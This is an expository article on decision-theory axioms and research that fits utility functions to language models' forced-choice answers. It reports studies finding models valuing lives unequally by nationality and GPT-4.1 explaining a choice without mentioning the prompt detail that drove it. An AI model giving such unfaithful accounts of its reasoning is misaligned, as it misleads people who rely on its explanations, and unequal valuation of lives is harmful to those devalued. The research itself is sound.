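# Judging AI systems by the axioms of rational preference

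## Preferences, axioms and utility functions

Decision theory is the study of choice among options whose results are uncertain. The agent is whoever or whatever makes the choice, usually a person. Decision theorists mostly study whether an agent's preferences are consistent with one another, rather than whether the things it wants are worth wanting. They define consistency by a few conditions, called axioms. An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms chooses as if it had assigned a number to each possible result and then picked the option with the highest probability-weighted average. The number is the result's utility, and the average is the option's expected utility.

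Researchers now apply the same axioms to AI systems, mainly to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model will answer thousands of questions about which of two things it prefers, so a tester can check its answers against the axioms far more thoroughly than anyone could check a person's. The meaning of a pass or a failure depends a good deal on what the axioms and theorems establish about agents in general.

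The theory began in 1654, when Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat exchanged letters on how to divide the stakes of a gambling game that ends early. Pascal proposed giving each player the expected monetary value of his position, which is the sum of each amount he might win multiplied by its probability. In *Decision Theory*, a chapter for the Oxford Handbook of Probability and Philosophy, the philosopher Lara Buchak recounts why this rule did not last. A lottery that pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8 and so on forever has an infinite expected value, since each term adds 50 cents, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. A person also should not stake her last dollar on an even chance of two dollars if losing it means going hungry. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli suggested using the expected utility of money instead, with each extra dollar adding less utility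 the richer a person already is.

That raised the problem of where the numbers come from. In the early twentieth century a group of economists, the ordinalists, held that choices reveal only an order. If someone picks tea over coffee, tea has more utility for her, but the choice doesn't show how much more. The objection is serious because averages of merely ordinal numbers are meaningless, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates. An even gamble between results numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and one between results numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first looks better. But if only the order of the numbers matters, the 5 could just as well be a 10, which would make the second look better. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, solved the problem by showing that an agent's choices among gambles reveal the distances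 between its utilities as well as their order.

### Preferences and lotteries

A preference ranks one option against another. The notation A ≽ B means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B. If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, the agent prefers A to B, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between A and B, written A ∼ B.

Theorists disagree about what a preference is. Some take it to be a disposition to choose, and others take it to be a judgment that one option is better or more worth choosing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists favour the judgment reading, while the disposition reading has long been popular among economists. The mathematics is the same on both readings, but some of the axioms look much more demanding on one than on the other.

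An outcome is a possible result for the agent, described to include everything about it that the agent cares about. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and the probabilities add up to 1. A medical treatment with a 90% chance of cure is a lottery in this sense, and so is a sure thing, which gives one outcome probability 1.

The prizes in a lottery can themselves be lotteries. If p is a probability, pA + (1−p)C is the mixture that yields A with probability p and otherwise C. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025), which sets out the theory for the proof-checking software Lean, gives an example with three outcomes. One lottery has probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another has 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Choosing the first lottery with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4 produces overall chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The mixture is the lottery with those chances,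 so the agent must be indifferent to whether the outcome is drawn in one stage or two. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this as a further axiom, the reduction of compound lotteries, but most presentations build it into the definition of a lottery.

### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern preferences over lotteries. In what follows A, B and C can be any lotteries, including sure outcomes.

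- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. In symbols, A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then it ranks A at least as high as C. In symbols, if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. In symbols, for every p above 0 and up to 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C.
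- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. In symbols, if A ≻ B ≻ C, there is a p strictly between 0 and 1 for which pA + (1−p)C ∼ B.

Completeness is almost automatic if preferences are dispositions to choose, because an agent that has to pick will pick something. If preferences are judgments, it is a strong demand. Johanna Thoma's survey chapter *Decision Theory* discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's case of a young man who must either care for his sick mother or join the French Resistance. He may think at length and still rank neither option above the other. This is not indifference, because a slight improvement to one option should tip someone who is indifferent, whereas a slightly more comfortable journey to the front would leave this man as torn as before. Options related in this way are incomparable. Many decision theorists accept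 such gaps in an agent's preferences and require only that the agent could fill them without violating the other axioms. Thoma points out that there are usually several ways to fill them, so several different utility functions describe the agent equally well.

Transitivity rules out cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If an agent's preferences are also complete, any finite set of options can be ranked from worst to best, with ties allowed. Any numbers that increase with rank, and are equal for tied options, are ordinal utilities that represent this ranking. The other two axioms concern preferences between gambles. These preferences determine the relative sizes of the differences between utilities.

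Under the independence axiom, an agent that prefers A to B should also prefer a coin flip that gives A on heads and C on tails to one that gives B on heads and C on tails. If the coin lands tails, the agent gets C whichever it chose. If it lands heads, the agent gets A or B, and it prefers A. So C seems irrelevant to the decision. Critics reply that the value of one outcome in a gamble can depend on what the other outcomes are. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate the axiom and see nothing wrong with doing so.

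The "if and only if" in independence is needed to rule out some agents that don't maximise expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only one direction, that if A ≽ B, then the mixture containing A ranks at least as high as the mixture containing B. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C when each is certain, but regards every genuine gamble among the three as exactly as good as B. This agent satisfies the one-way version and the other three axioms. Yet it is indifferent between a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of A, with C otherwise, which is impossible for an expected utility maximiser that prefers A to C. Li avoids the problem by stating the axiom twice, once for strict preference and once for indifference.

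Continuity excludes outcomes so terrible that no chance of them, however small, is worth taking. Many people say at first that they would never risk their lives for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a tiny risk of death. The example shows that continuity is less outlandish than it sounds, but it doesn't prove that a rational agent must accept a small enough risk of any loss for the sake of any gain.

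### The theorem, with an example

A representation theorem is a proof that preferences obey certain axioms if and only if one can describe them as maximising a certain kind of function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for a finite set of outcomes, runs as follows. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that for all lotteries A and B

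A ≽ B if and only if EU(A) ≥ EU(B),

where the expected utility of a lottery with outcomes x₁, …, xₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ is

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The function u is unique up to a positive affine transformation. That is, if u represents the agent's preferences, then so does a·u + b for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function does.

Suppose a traveller is stuck at an airport. The best outcome is getting home tonight, the worst is getting home in a week, and getting home tomorrow is in between. We can give the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, since the two ends of the scale are arbitrary. The traveller then chooses between a certain flight tomorrow and a gamble that gets her home tonight with probability p and otherwise in a week. At p = 0.9 she takes the gamble, at p = 0.5 she takes the certain flight, and at p = 0.7 she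 finds the two equally good. The gamble at p = 0.7 has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so getting home tomorrow also has a utility of 0.7.

That single number settles how she must rank lotteries she has never considered. Let lottery L give her a 50% chance of tonight, 20% of tomorrow and 30% of next week, and let lottery M give her 10%, 80% and 10%. Then

EU(L) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.64,

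EU(M) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.66.

She should prefer M by a small margin. If tomorrow's flight were worth only 0.6 to her, the figures would be 0.62 for L and 0.58 for M, and she should prefer L.

The axioms require her to prefer M to L. She regards tomorrow's flight as exactly as good as a 70% chance of tonight's with next week's otherwise, so by independence she can substitute that gamble for tomorrow's flight in any lottery. In L, the 20% chance of tomorrow becomes a 14% chance of tonight and a 6% chance of next week. L is then as good as a 64% chance of tonight with next week otherwise, and the same substitution makes M as good as a 66% chance. Both lotteries now have the same two prizes, so by independence again she must prefer the one with the better chance of the better prize. Most of the theorem's proof consists of these steps, carried out for lotteries in general. A tester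 can use the axioms in the same way, because if the traveller stands by her answer about the 70% gamble and still prefers L to M, she has violated at least one of them.

The free choice of scale limits what anyone can conclude from a utility. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares utility with temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in both zero and unit. If the traveller's utilities are multiplied by 4 and increased by 1, the three outcomes have utilities of 1, 3.8 and 5. The two lotteries then have expected utilities of 3.56 and 3.64, so M still has the higher one. It would make no sense to call the best outcome "five times as good" as the worst, because the worst had a utility of 0 on the old scale. Ratios between differences in utility stay the same on every scale, so the step from next week to tomorrow is always 70% of the step from next week to tonight. Utilities also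 cannot be compared across agents. Two travellers might both answer 0.7 even though one is desperate to get home and the other barely minds.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, but in 1954 Leonard Savage derived them from preferences, along with utilities. In his framework the agent chooses among acts, and the outcome of an act depends on which state of the world is actual. Breaking a sixth egg into an omelette yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a ruined one if it is rotten. Preferences between bets reveal the agent's beliefs. If an agent would rather receive a prize on heads than the same prize on tails, it treats heads as more likely. One of Savage's axioms is that this ranking of bets stays the same whatever the prize. Another, the sure-thing principle, plays the role of the independence axiom by requiring that a preference between two acts not depend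 on the states in which they yield the same outcome. From his axioms Savage proved that there is exactly one probability function over states, and a utility function unique up to a positive affine transformation, such that the agent ranks acts by the expected utility calculated from the two. The result requires the agent to have preferences over a very large set of acts. Thoma complains that this set includes acts that bring about the same happy outcome in every state, even one in which the world ends tomorrow.

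### What the theorems license

Both theorems derive utilities from an agent's preferences, and neither refers to how the agent arrived at those preferences. Two programs could make the same choices in different ways. The first stores a utility for each outcome, multiplies by the probabilities, adds up the products and picks the lottery with the larger sum. The second has a long table, copied from the first program's past decisions, that lists which lottery to pick out of every pair it will ever meet. Any utility function that represents one program's choices also represents the other's, yet only the first program computes an expected utility. The theorem therefore supports describing each program as maximising expected utility, but not any conclusion about what happens inside it.

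Thoma stresses that an agent that can be represented as an expected utility maximiser may also be represented in a quite different way. Buchak cites an example by the philosopher Lyle Zynda, in which an agent's degrees of belief break the laws of probability and it does not choose by maximising expected utility relative to them, yet it has the same preferences as an ordinary maximiser. Mathematics alone will therefore not settle the further dispute over whether the numbers from a representation theorem ever amount to an agent's real beliefs and desires.

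Caution is also needed in saying that an agent whose preferences violate the axioms fails to maximise its utility function. For those who think utility only summarises preferences, this makes no sense, because such an agent has no utility function. On their view, the instruction "maximise expected utility" can only mean "have preferences that some utility function fits". Others think utility is a real psychological quantity, such as strength of desire, so they can consistently say that an agent has utilities and chooses badly by them. But they need to explain how to find out what those utilities are when the agent's choices do not reveal them.

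### Three uses of the theory, and two views of machines

Buchak separates three uses of decision theory, and the axioms play a different part in each. In the normative use, they are standards for what an agent's preferences ought to be, and a violation is a fault in the agent. In the interpretive use, a theorist assumes that the agent more or less meets the standards and infers its beliefs and desires from its choices. If someone nearly always takes an umbrella when the forecast gives at least a 50% chance of rain, but one day leaves it at home under a black sky, the theorist concludes that she still dislikes getting wet and made a mistake. If an agent's choices are too chaotic to interpret this way, the theorist can't make sense of them as actions.

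Mainly psychologists and economists use the axioms descriptively, to model what agents in fact prefer. When people systematically depart from expected utility, descriptive theorists change the theory. An interpretive theorist has reason to resist such changes, because she must assume that agents are roughly rational to identify any of their beliefs and desires.

Thoma distinguishes between two normative uses of expected utility theory, which are to guide an agent's deliberation and to judge its action from outside. This distinction matters a good deal for machines. An action may be rational by the outside standard even if the agent never calculated anything. The theory might even be a sound standard but a poor guide, if agents who try to work out their expected utilities do worse than agents who follow simple rules of thumb.

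This means the theory can be applied to AI systems in two ways. On the implementation view, one judges a system by whether its mechanism carries out, or approximates, a decision procedure. The program must contain something that works as probabilities and utilities, and must combine them as the procedure prescribes. The table-driven program above would fail this test however orderly its choices.

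On the interpretation view, one judges a system by the beliefs and desires that best make sense of its behaviour. The table-driven program and the calculating one would then receive the same judgement if they behaved alike. A system whose behaviour had no stable interpretation would have no preferences to test against the axioms.

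## Reading preferences from a model's answers

An economist can study a person's preferences by watching what the person buys or by offering them real bets. Language models seldom have anything of their own to spend, so researchers mostly ask them questions. They typically describe two options, label them A and B, and tell the model to reply with one letter. Researchers call this a forced choice because the model may not answer "neither" or "it depends". Deriving a utility function from these answers takes several steps, most of which add an assumption.

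### From a prompt to a probability

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Engineers call these scores logits. A formula named softmax converts the logits into probabilities, and the software then draws the next token at random with those probabilities. If "A" and "B" have logits u_A and u_B, and every other token is too unlikely to matter, the formula is

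P(A) = exp(u_A/τ) / [exp(u_A/τ) + exp(u_B/τ)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)/τ)].

Here τ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can often set. At a given temperature, only the gap between the two logits affects the result. Suppose the gap is 1.1 in favour of A. At temperature 1, A is about three times as likely as B, because exp(1.1) is about 3, so A gets 75% of the answers. At temperature 0.5 the gap counts double and A gets 90%. At temperature 2 it counts half and A gets 63%. The model's scores are the same in all three cases, so a percentage is little evidence of how strong a preference is unless the tester also reports the temperature. Changing the temperature never changes which letter is more likely.

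Economists have long used the same formula for human choices. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that softmax is equivalent to a random utility model, in which a chooser adds a random error to a fixed score for each option and picks the highest total. For options A and B, the totals are u_A + τε_A and u_B + τε_B, where the errors ε_A and ε_B are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)).

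The proof for two options is short. Write d for the gap divided by the temperature, (u_A − u_B)/τ. A wins whenever ε_B is below ε_A + d. If ε_A has the value x, this happens with probability exp(−e^(−(x+d))). Averaging over all values of x, weighted by the Gumbel density e^(−x)exp(−e^(−x)), gives

P(A) = ∫ e^(−x) exp(−e^(−x)(1 + e^(−d))) dx = 1/(1 + e^(−d)),

which is the softmax formula again. (Substituting t = e^(−x) turns the integral into a simple exponential one.) The result also holds for longer menus.

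Economists have to infer a human subject's fixed scores from choices, but researchers can read an open-weight model's logits directly, because anyone can inspect its internal numbers. For most proprietary models, testers ask the same question many times and estimate the gap between the logits from how often each answer comes up. If A comes up in 75 of 100 answers at temperature 1, the estimated gap is ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.1, with a standard error of about 0.23.

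The equivalence applies to one token at a time. Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so the logits for the final letter vary with that reasoning. The overall share of A answers is an average over many possible chains, and it need not come from a single pair of fixed scores. Buchanan and Foster avoid this problem by testing only models that answer immediately.

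### When a logit counts as a utility

The equivalence holds for any prompt. After "The capital of France is", a model gives "Paris" a higher logit than "Lyon", and one could write its output as fixed scores plus Gumbel noise, but nobody would conclude that the model prefers Paris. Calling a logit a utility therefore needs a further reason.

Buchanan and Foster state the assumption they need as an equation:

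u_i(x) = κV_i(x) + ζ(x).

The logit of label i in prompt x is the utility V of the option behind that label, multiplied by a positive constant κ, plus a term ζ that is the same for every token in the prompt. Subtracting one logit from another cancels ζ. κ has to be the same in every prompt for a logit gap of 1.1 to always represent the same difference in utility.

This assumption can fail, so it is worth testing. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation. For the seven open-weight models, a simple formula that rewards return and penalises risk accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation in the logit gaps. This is decent evidence that the logits follow the content of the options, at least for portfolios, but the fit was measured after correcting for the labels. Several models put nearly all their probability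 on one letter even when both letters stood for the same portfolio, so Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders and averaged out the difference. The constant κ also ranged from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Gemma 4 31B, so raw logit gaps are no more comparable across models than utilities are across people.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also measured the distances in utility between outcomes differently, by the gambles an agent would accept. Here the distances come from the logits, or from how often the model picks one option over the other. The two scales need not agree. A model might choose B over C 90% of the time, while its choices among gambles imply that B is only very slightly better than C.

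Some researchers look for evidence of preferences in a model's internal activity. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes linear probes, simple formulas trained to predict a model's choices between tasks from that activity. In Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, the probes identified a direction in the activity that tracked the models' preferences as prompts and situations changed. This is better evidence than answers alone that something inside the model works like a value. Without such evidence, it is more cautious to follow *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences*, which uses the word "preference" for simplicity but allows that the answers may come from algorithms unrelated to preference as people understand it.

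### Fitting utilities to 23 models

*Utility Engineering* (February 2025) is the best-known attempt to fit utility functions to language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. They showed models two descriptions at a time and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers. In most experiments, they ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1.

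They then fitted a Thurstone model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome a mean utility μ and a variance σ², with normally distributed errors in place of Gumbel ones. The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If x wins 15 of 20 answers, the quantity in the outer brackets should be about 0.67. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, an algorithm chose which pairs to ask about, favouring outcomes with close fitted utilities and few comparisons so far.

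Mazeika and colleagues compared the results with each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Higher-scoring models were more decisive, meaning that their pooled answers lay further from 50–50. They also had fewer cycles among sets of three outcomes. The rate fell below 1% for the largest models, where coin-flipping would produce 25%. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately as models grew. (A low cycle rate does not show that the percentages themselves fit one scale, which requires stronger, stochastic versions of transitivity.)

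The team also checked whether the utility fitted to a lottery matched its expected utility. The mismatch was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores. This was also true for uncertain events whose probabilities the prompt did not give, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election. For those events, the correlation between MMLU score and error was about −0.68. When the models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest ones named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time.

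Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. The evidence for an ordering is good, though the wide range of outcomes makes one easier to find. Almost any chooser that understands the descriptions will rank a kayak above an asteroid impact. Three outcomes drawn at random from such a range will therefore seldom produce a cycle, and outcomes closer in value are a harder test.

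The models are also old. The main text counts 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models, and an appendix lists 33, all from 2023 and 2024. They include GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2 and the Llama series from 2 to 3.3. None of them reasons at length before answering. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) reports that models comply with the four axioms more often when they reason first. The trend may well have continued, then, but the 2025 data can't establish that.

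### Stable preferences and averages

The finding that drew the most attention was about the value of lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve for each country, with utility growing as the logarithm of the number. Setting two curves equal gives an exchange rate between lives in the two countries. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. Such rates are fragile because, with logarithmic curves, adding a fixed amount to one country's utilities multiplies its exchange rate. A modest bias in the answers can therefore produce a ratio of several to one.

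*Do LLMs Have Desires* reports that a repeat of the paired-choice procedure found coherent preferences in every model tested. Most were sensible, such as saving more lives rather than fewer, but the models again valued people from sub-Saharan Africa well above people from Western Europe. The post also questions what paired choices can show, because people demonstrate that they value something by working for it, and picking a letter gives a model no opportunity to do so. The post proposes telling the model that good performance on a task will bring about an outcome, then checking whether the model does better for outcomes it ranks higher.

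Another objection is that averaging can hide how much a model's preferences depend on the way a question is asked. Nottingham's *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions* draws on researcher Daniel Paleka's distinction between strong preferences, which persist across reasonable changes of wording, framing and context, and weak preferences, which are statistical tendencies that appear in averages over many trials and flip under different conditions. Suppose a tester tries ten wordings of a question. One model picks x 60% of the time under every wording, while another always picks x under six wordings and never under the other four. Both average 60%, and a Thurstone fit to the pooled answers gives x the same slight edge in both, even though the second model doesn't show a slight preference under any single wording.

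Mazeika and colleagues tested the effect of rewording on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They varied the language, punctuation, phrasing and labels, and put unrelated software-engineering text before the question. The fitted utilities correlated highly across all these changes. But when a list runs from disasters to gifts, the correlation can stay high even if many outcomes with similar utilities swap places, and exchange rates depend on those close comparisons.

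Nottingham goes further and doubts that utility functions are a useful way to model these systems. She prefers to think of a model as having a state and a set of probabilities for moving out of it. She objects partly that the output is random, but this is a weak objection because random utility models exist to handle randomness. Her stronger point is that each prompt puts the model in a different state, and the preferences found in one state may conflict with those in another. How much this matters probably varies by topic; for example, nothing in the evidence suggests that rewording would make GPT-4o's answers favor the asteroid.

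### What a forced choice hides

Averaging makes completeness especially hard to test. In a forced choice, every valid answer names an option, so no answer can show that a model ranks neither option above the other. To tell incomparability from indifference, a tester has to improve one option slightly, which should create a preference for it only if the agent was indifferent.

Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car. It answered "A", the first option, in both orders. With $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car. They conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when the format doesn't allow it. As further evidence, they show that utility models fit better when such answers count as 50–50.

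Incomparability would produce the same results as indifference. An agent might have two ways of valuing the car, one at $2,000 and one at $5,000, and have a preference only when both agree. Both favour the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000, but they disagree at $3,000 and still disagree at $3,100. An agent that was indifferent at $3,000 would take the $3,100. Raising the sum by $100 can therefore separate the two explanations, but tripling it can't, because both kinds of agent would then take the money. The improvement in fit can't separate them either, because answers that merely follow the letter A carry no information about the ranking, whatever the reason for them.

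The test also works with noisy answers. Suppose a model picks $3,100 over $3,000 in 95% of trials and splits evenly between $3,000 and the car. If each option has one fixed score plus Gumbel noise, $3,100 scores 2.94 higher than $3,000, and $3,000 scores the same as the car. The model should then pick $3,100 over the car in 95% of trials too. A result near 50% would rule out fixed scores with Gumbel noise.

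A Thurstone model that allows each option its own variance could fit even this result. For example, the means could be 0 for $3,000 and the car and 0.1 for $3,100, with standard deviations of 0.043 for both sums of money and 2 for the car. The formula then predicts that $3,100 is chosen over $3,000 95% of the time, but over the car only 52% of the time. The Thurstone model represents what looks like incomparability as a large variance for the car. Mazeika and colleagues fit a separate variance for each outcome, so a good fit to their data doesn't show that an AI model's preferences are complete.

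### Three measures of completeness

Researchers have given the name completeness, or a similar name, to at least three measures. Mazeika and colleagues measure decisiveness and interpret its increase with scale as emerging completeness. Others count the answers in which a model declines to choose or its choice depends on the order of the options. Buchanan and Foster add up the probability that the model gives to the permitted labels. Their totals range from 0.758 for Llama 3.1 70B to 1.000 for several other models. A total of exactly 1 is impossible at any positive temperature, because softmax gives every token some probability.

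Four imaginary models show how far these measures can come apart.

| Imaginary model | Decisiveness, both orders pooled | Order-dependent answers | Probability on "A" and "B" | Complete preferences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent between all options, picks at random | Low | None | 1 | Yes |
| Always answers "A" | Low | All | 1 | Unknown |
| Ranks everything firmly, but often starts its reply with an asterisk | High | None | Below 1 | Yes |
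| Ranks few pairs, and settles the rest by alphabetical order of the descriptions | High | None | 1 | No |

Decisiveness penalises indifference, which the axiom allows, and rewards arbitrary tie-breaking. Order-dependent answers are a useful warning sign, but they can come from indifference, incomparability or a habit of picking the first letter. The probability on permitted labels measures whether the model follows the answer format. Gemma 4 scored 1.000 on this measure while putting nearly all its probability on one letter when the two portfolios were identical.

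### Indecision over kidneys

Giving the model an explicit option not to choose is more direct. In *Who Gets the Kidney*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models choices from earlier studies of human subjects. Each question describes two patients by age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and asks which of them should receive the only available kidney. Over 14 such questions, 17.31% of human answers went against the majority choice. For eight models, the share ranged from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

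That comparison is between many people and one model sampled many times. People who disagree may each have firm preferences, so the gap doesn't show that individuals are less decisive than models. Dickerson and colleagues reply that anyone who deploys a single model will get its distribution of answers. That is a fair point about deployment, but it doesn't help us judge completeness.

The next experiment, which is more relevant here, added the option of flipping a coin. Human subjects used it regularly, but models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it the most of any model, though far less than people. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

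Even a model's firm answers to one prompt can depend on how the prompt presents the case. When Dickerson and colleagues described the patients in the opposite order, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preferred patient in 36% of the cases, while Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. In their temperature data, for two patients who differed only by one drink a day, GPT-4o always chose the lighter drinker at temperature 1 and always the heavier one at temperatures 0 and 2. Changing the softmax temperature can't change which option is more likely in a single-token choice from a fixed prompt. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash also reversed on this case, so a difference in the prompts or the conversation is a more likely cause than the temperature.

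The team also trained four smaller open models on 3,960 human decisions. Before training, none of them ever flipped a coin instead of choosing. Afterwards they often did, but they had not learned which choices people find hard. More than 60% of their coin flips came where the human had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the human had flipped.

### Stated principles and choices in context

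Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they show by choosing. A language model expresses both as text, so researchers usually treat its answers to general questions as stated preferences and its choices in concrete scenarios as revealed ones. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions, with ten paraphrases and several scenarios for each. They compared how often a model endorsed a principle in the general questions with how often it acted on that principle in the scenarios. The difference averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For one question about risk, GPT-4.1 had the maximum difference of 1 because it endorsed a principle every time and never followed it.

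Not every such deviation is an inconsistency. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then had a driverless car swerve into one person to spare five, but refused to have it swerve into two. Gu and colleagues count the refusal as a deviation, but a person could consistently accept one death to save five and reject two. General questions that ask for a yes or a no also have their own problems. Huang (2026) notes in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* that "no" is at once a verdict, a particular word and the last option on the page.

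In a more troubling case, GPT-4.1 was asked to choose a romantic partner. It picked the more attractive candidate when the prompt cast it as Peter and the higher earner when the prompt cast it as Kate. Asked to explain the second choice, it cited compatibility and didn't mention being cast as Kate, the only difference between the prompts. A model's explanation of its choices is thus weak evidence of what they depend on.

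Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, on average across most categories, so Gu and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. They suspect that its training was designed to avoid criticism, but gaps in its preferences would produce much the same answers, and excluding it makes the remaining sample look more decisive. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) found that letting models stay neutral or abstain when stating preferences substantially raised the rank correlation with the preferences revealed in context, across 24 models. Some of the reported gap between stated and revealed preferences therefore comes from forcing models to state preferences they hold weakly or don't hold.

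Even a strong correlation between models' stated preferences and their behavior needs careful interpretation. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior* (2026) objects that one earlier validation compared different models with each other. Models that endorse honesty more strongly might behave better on average even if, within each model, stronger preferences affect behavior no more than weaker ones.

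### Whether rationality requires completeness

One practical argument for completeness is that an agent can't avoid choosing. If it takes neither the car nor the money, it has in effect chosen to have neither. An agent with gaps in its preferences may also trade $3,100 for the car and then the car for $3,000, with no preference against either trade, and end up $100 poorer. Whether such an agent has to accept both trades is disputed. Anyone who wants to predict or correct its choices also has to work with several utility functions at once.

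Opponents answer that having to act doesn't create a preference. The young man in Sartre's example must stay with his mother or leave for the front, but he may judge neither option better even after he acts. Requiring a ranking would make him invent one. The two-valuation agent above also breaks no other axiom. It is transitive, never takes less money when more is on offer, and states no preference where its standards conflict. Dickerson and colleagues make a similar case for indecision in medicine, where hesitation can signal a moral conflict that calls for further deliberation. A system that always names a patient hides that conflict from the people who have to decide.

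The opponents have the stronger argument when preferences are judgments, such as when a doctor asks a model for advice. A system that trades on someone's behalf needs at least a rule for choosing between options when it has no preference, but it can have that rule without a complete ranking. Testers would then do better to record a missing preference as missing than as 50–50, because a 50–50 entry implies that the model prefers the car to $2,900 and $3,100 to the car, which may not be true.

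## Transitivity: cycles, noise and competing orderings

A language model asked to compare three options two at a time will sometimes pick A over B, B over C and C over A. Each answer is a random draw from the model's output probabilities, so even a chooser with transitive preferences can produce such a cycle. If each answer instead reflected a fixed preference, the cycle would violate transitivity and no utility function could describe the model.

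### Cycles from noise

Suppose a model has one ranking and makes random errors. Its choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, which is the softmax formula with one fixed score for each option. It picks A over B in 60% of its answers and B over C in 60%. The odds multiply under this formula, so it picks A over C with odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. A tester who asks about each pair once will see a cycle with probability

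0.6 × 0.6 × 0.31 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.69 ≈ 0.22.

Coin-flipping would produce cycles 25% of the time, so this model looks almost random even though it has a ranking. If the two 60% figures rise to 90%, the ranking stays the same but the cycle rate drops to 2%. The fall in cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found in larger models may therefore come partly from those models answering each comparison more consistently.

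Repeating each question and counting majorities removes most of this noise. A tester can also work out how many cycles noise alone would produce. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the share of cycles in models' choices between films with the shares produced by coin flips and by choices simulated from Bradley-Terry scores fitted to the same model. Only cycles beyond those in the Bradley-Terry simulation need further explanation.

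Such an excess is possible even though softmax always works with fixed scores. The equivalence with random utility that Buchanan and Foster describe holds within one prompt. Comparing three options in pairs takes three prompts, and a model may give A a much higher logit when it is paired with B than when it is paired with C. In their study, portfolio choices were almost perfectly transitive, but results on other subjects are less consistent.

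### Weak and strong transitivity

Because the answers are random, testers need versions of transitivity that apply to probabilities. Write P(AB) for the probability of choosing A over B, and suppose that P(AB) and P(BC) are both at least 1/2. The literature has three conditions on P(AC), each stricter than the one before:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: P(AC) is at least 1/2.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: P(AC) is at least as large as the smaller of P(AB) and P(BC).
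- Strong stochastic transitivity: P(AC) is at least as large as the larger of P(AB) and P(BC).

If A is chosen over B with probability 0.7 and B over C with probability 0.8, weak stochastic transitivity requires A to be chosen over C with probability at least 0.5. The moderate condition requires at least 0.7, and the strong condition at least 0.8. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) matches each condition to a family of utility models. The weak condition holds exactly when some utility function gives the higher value to whichever option in each pair is chosen more often.

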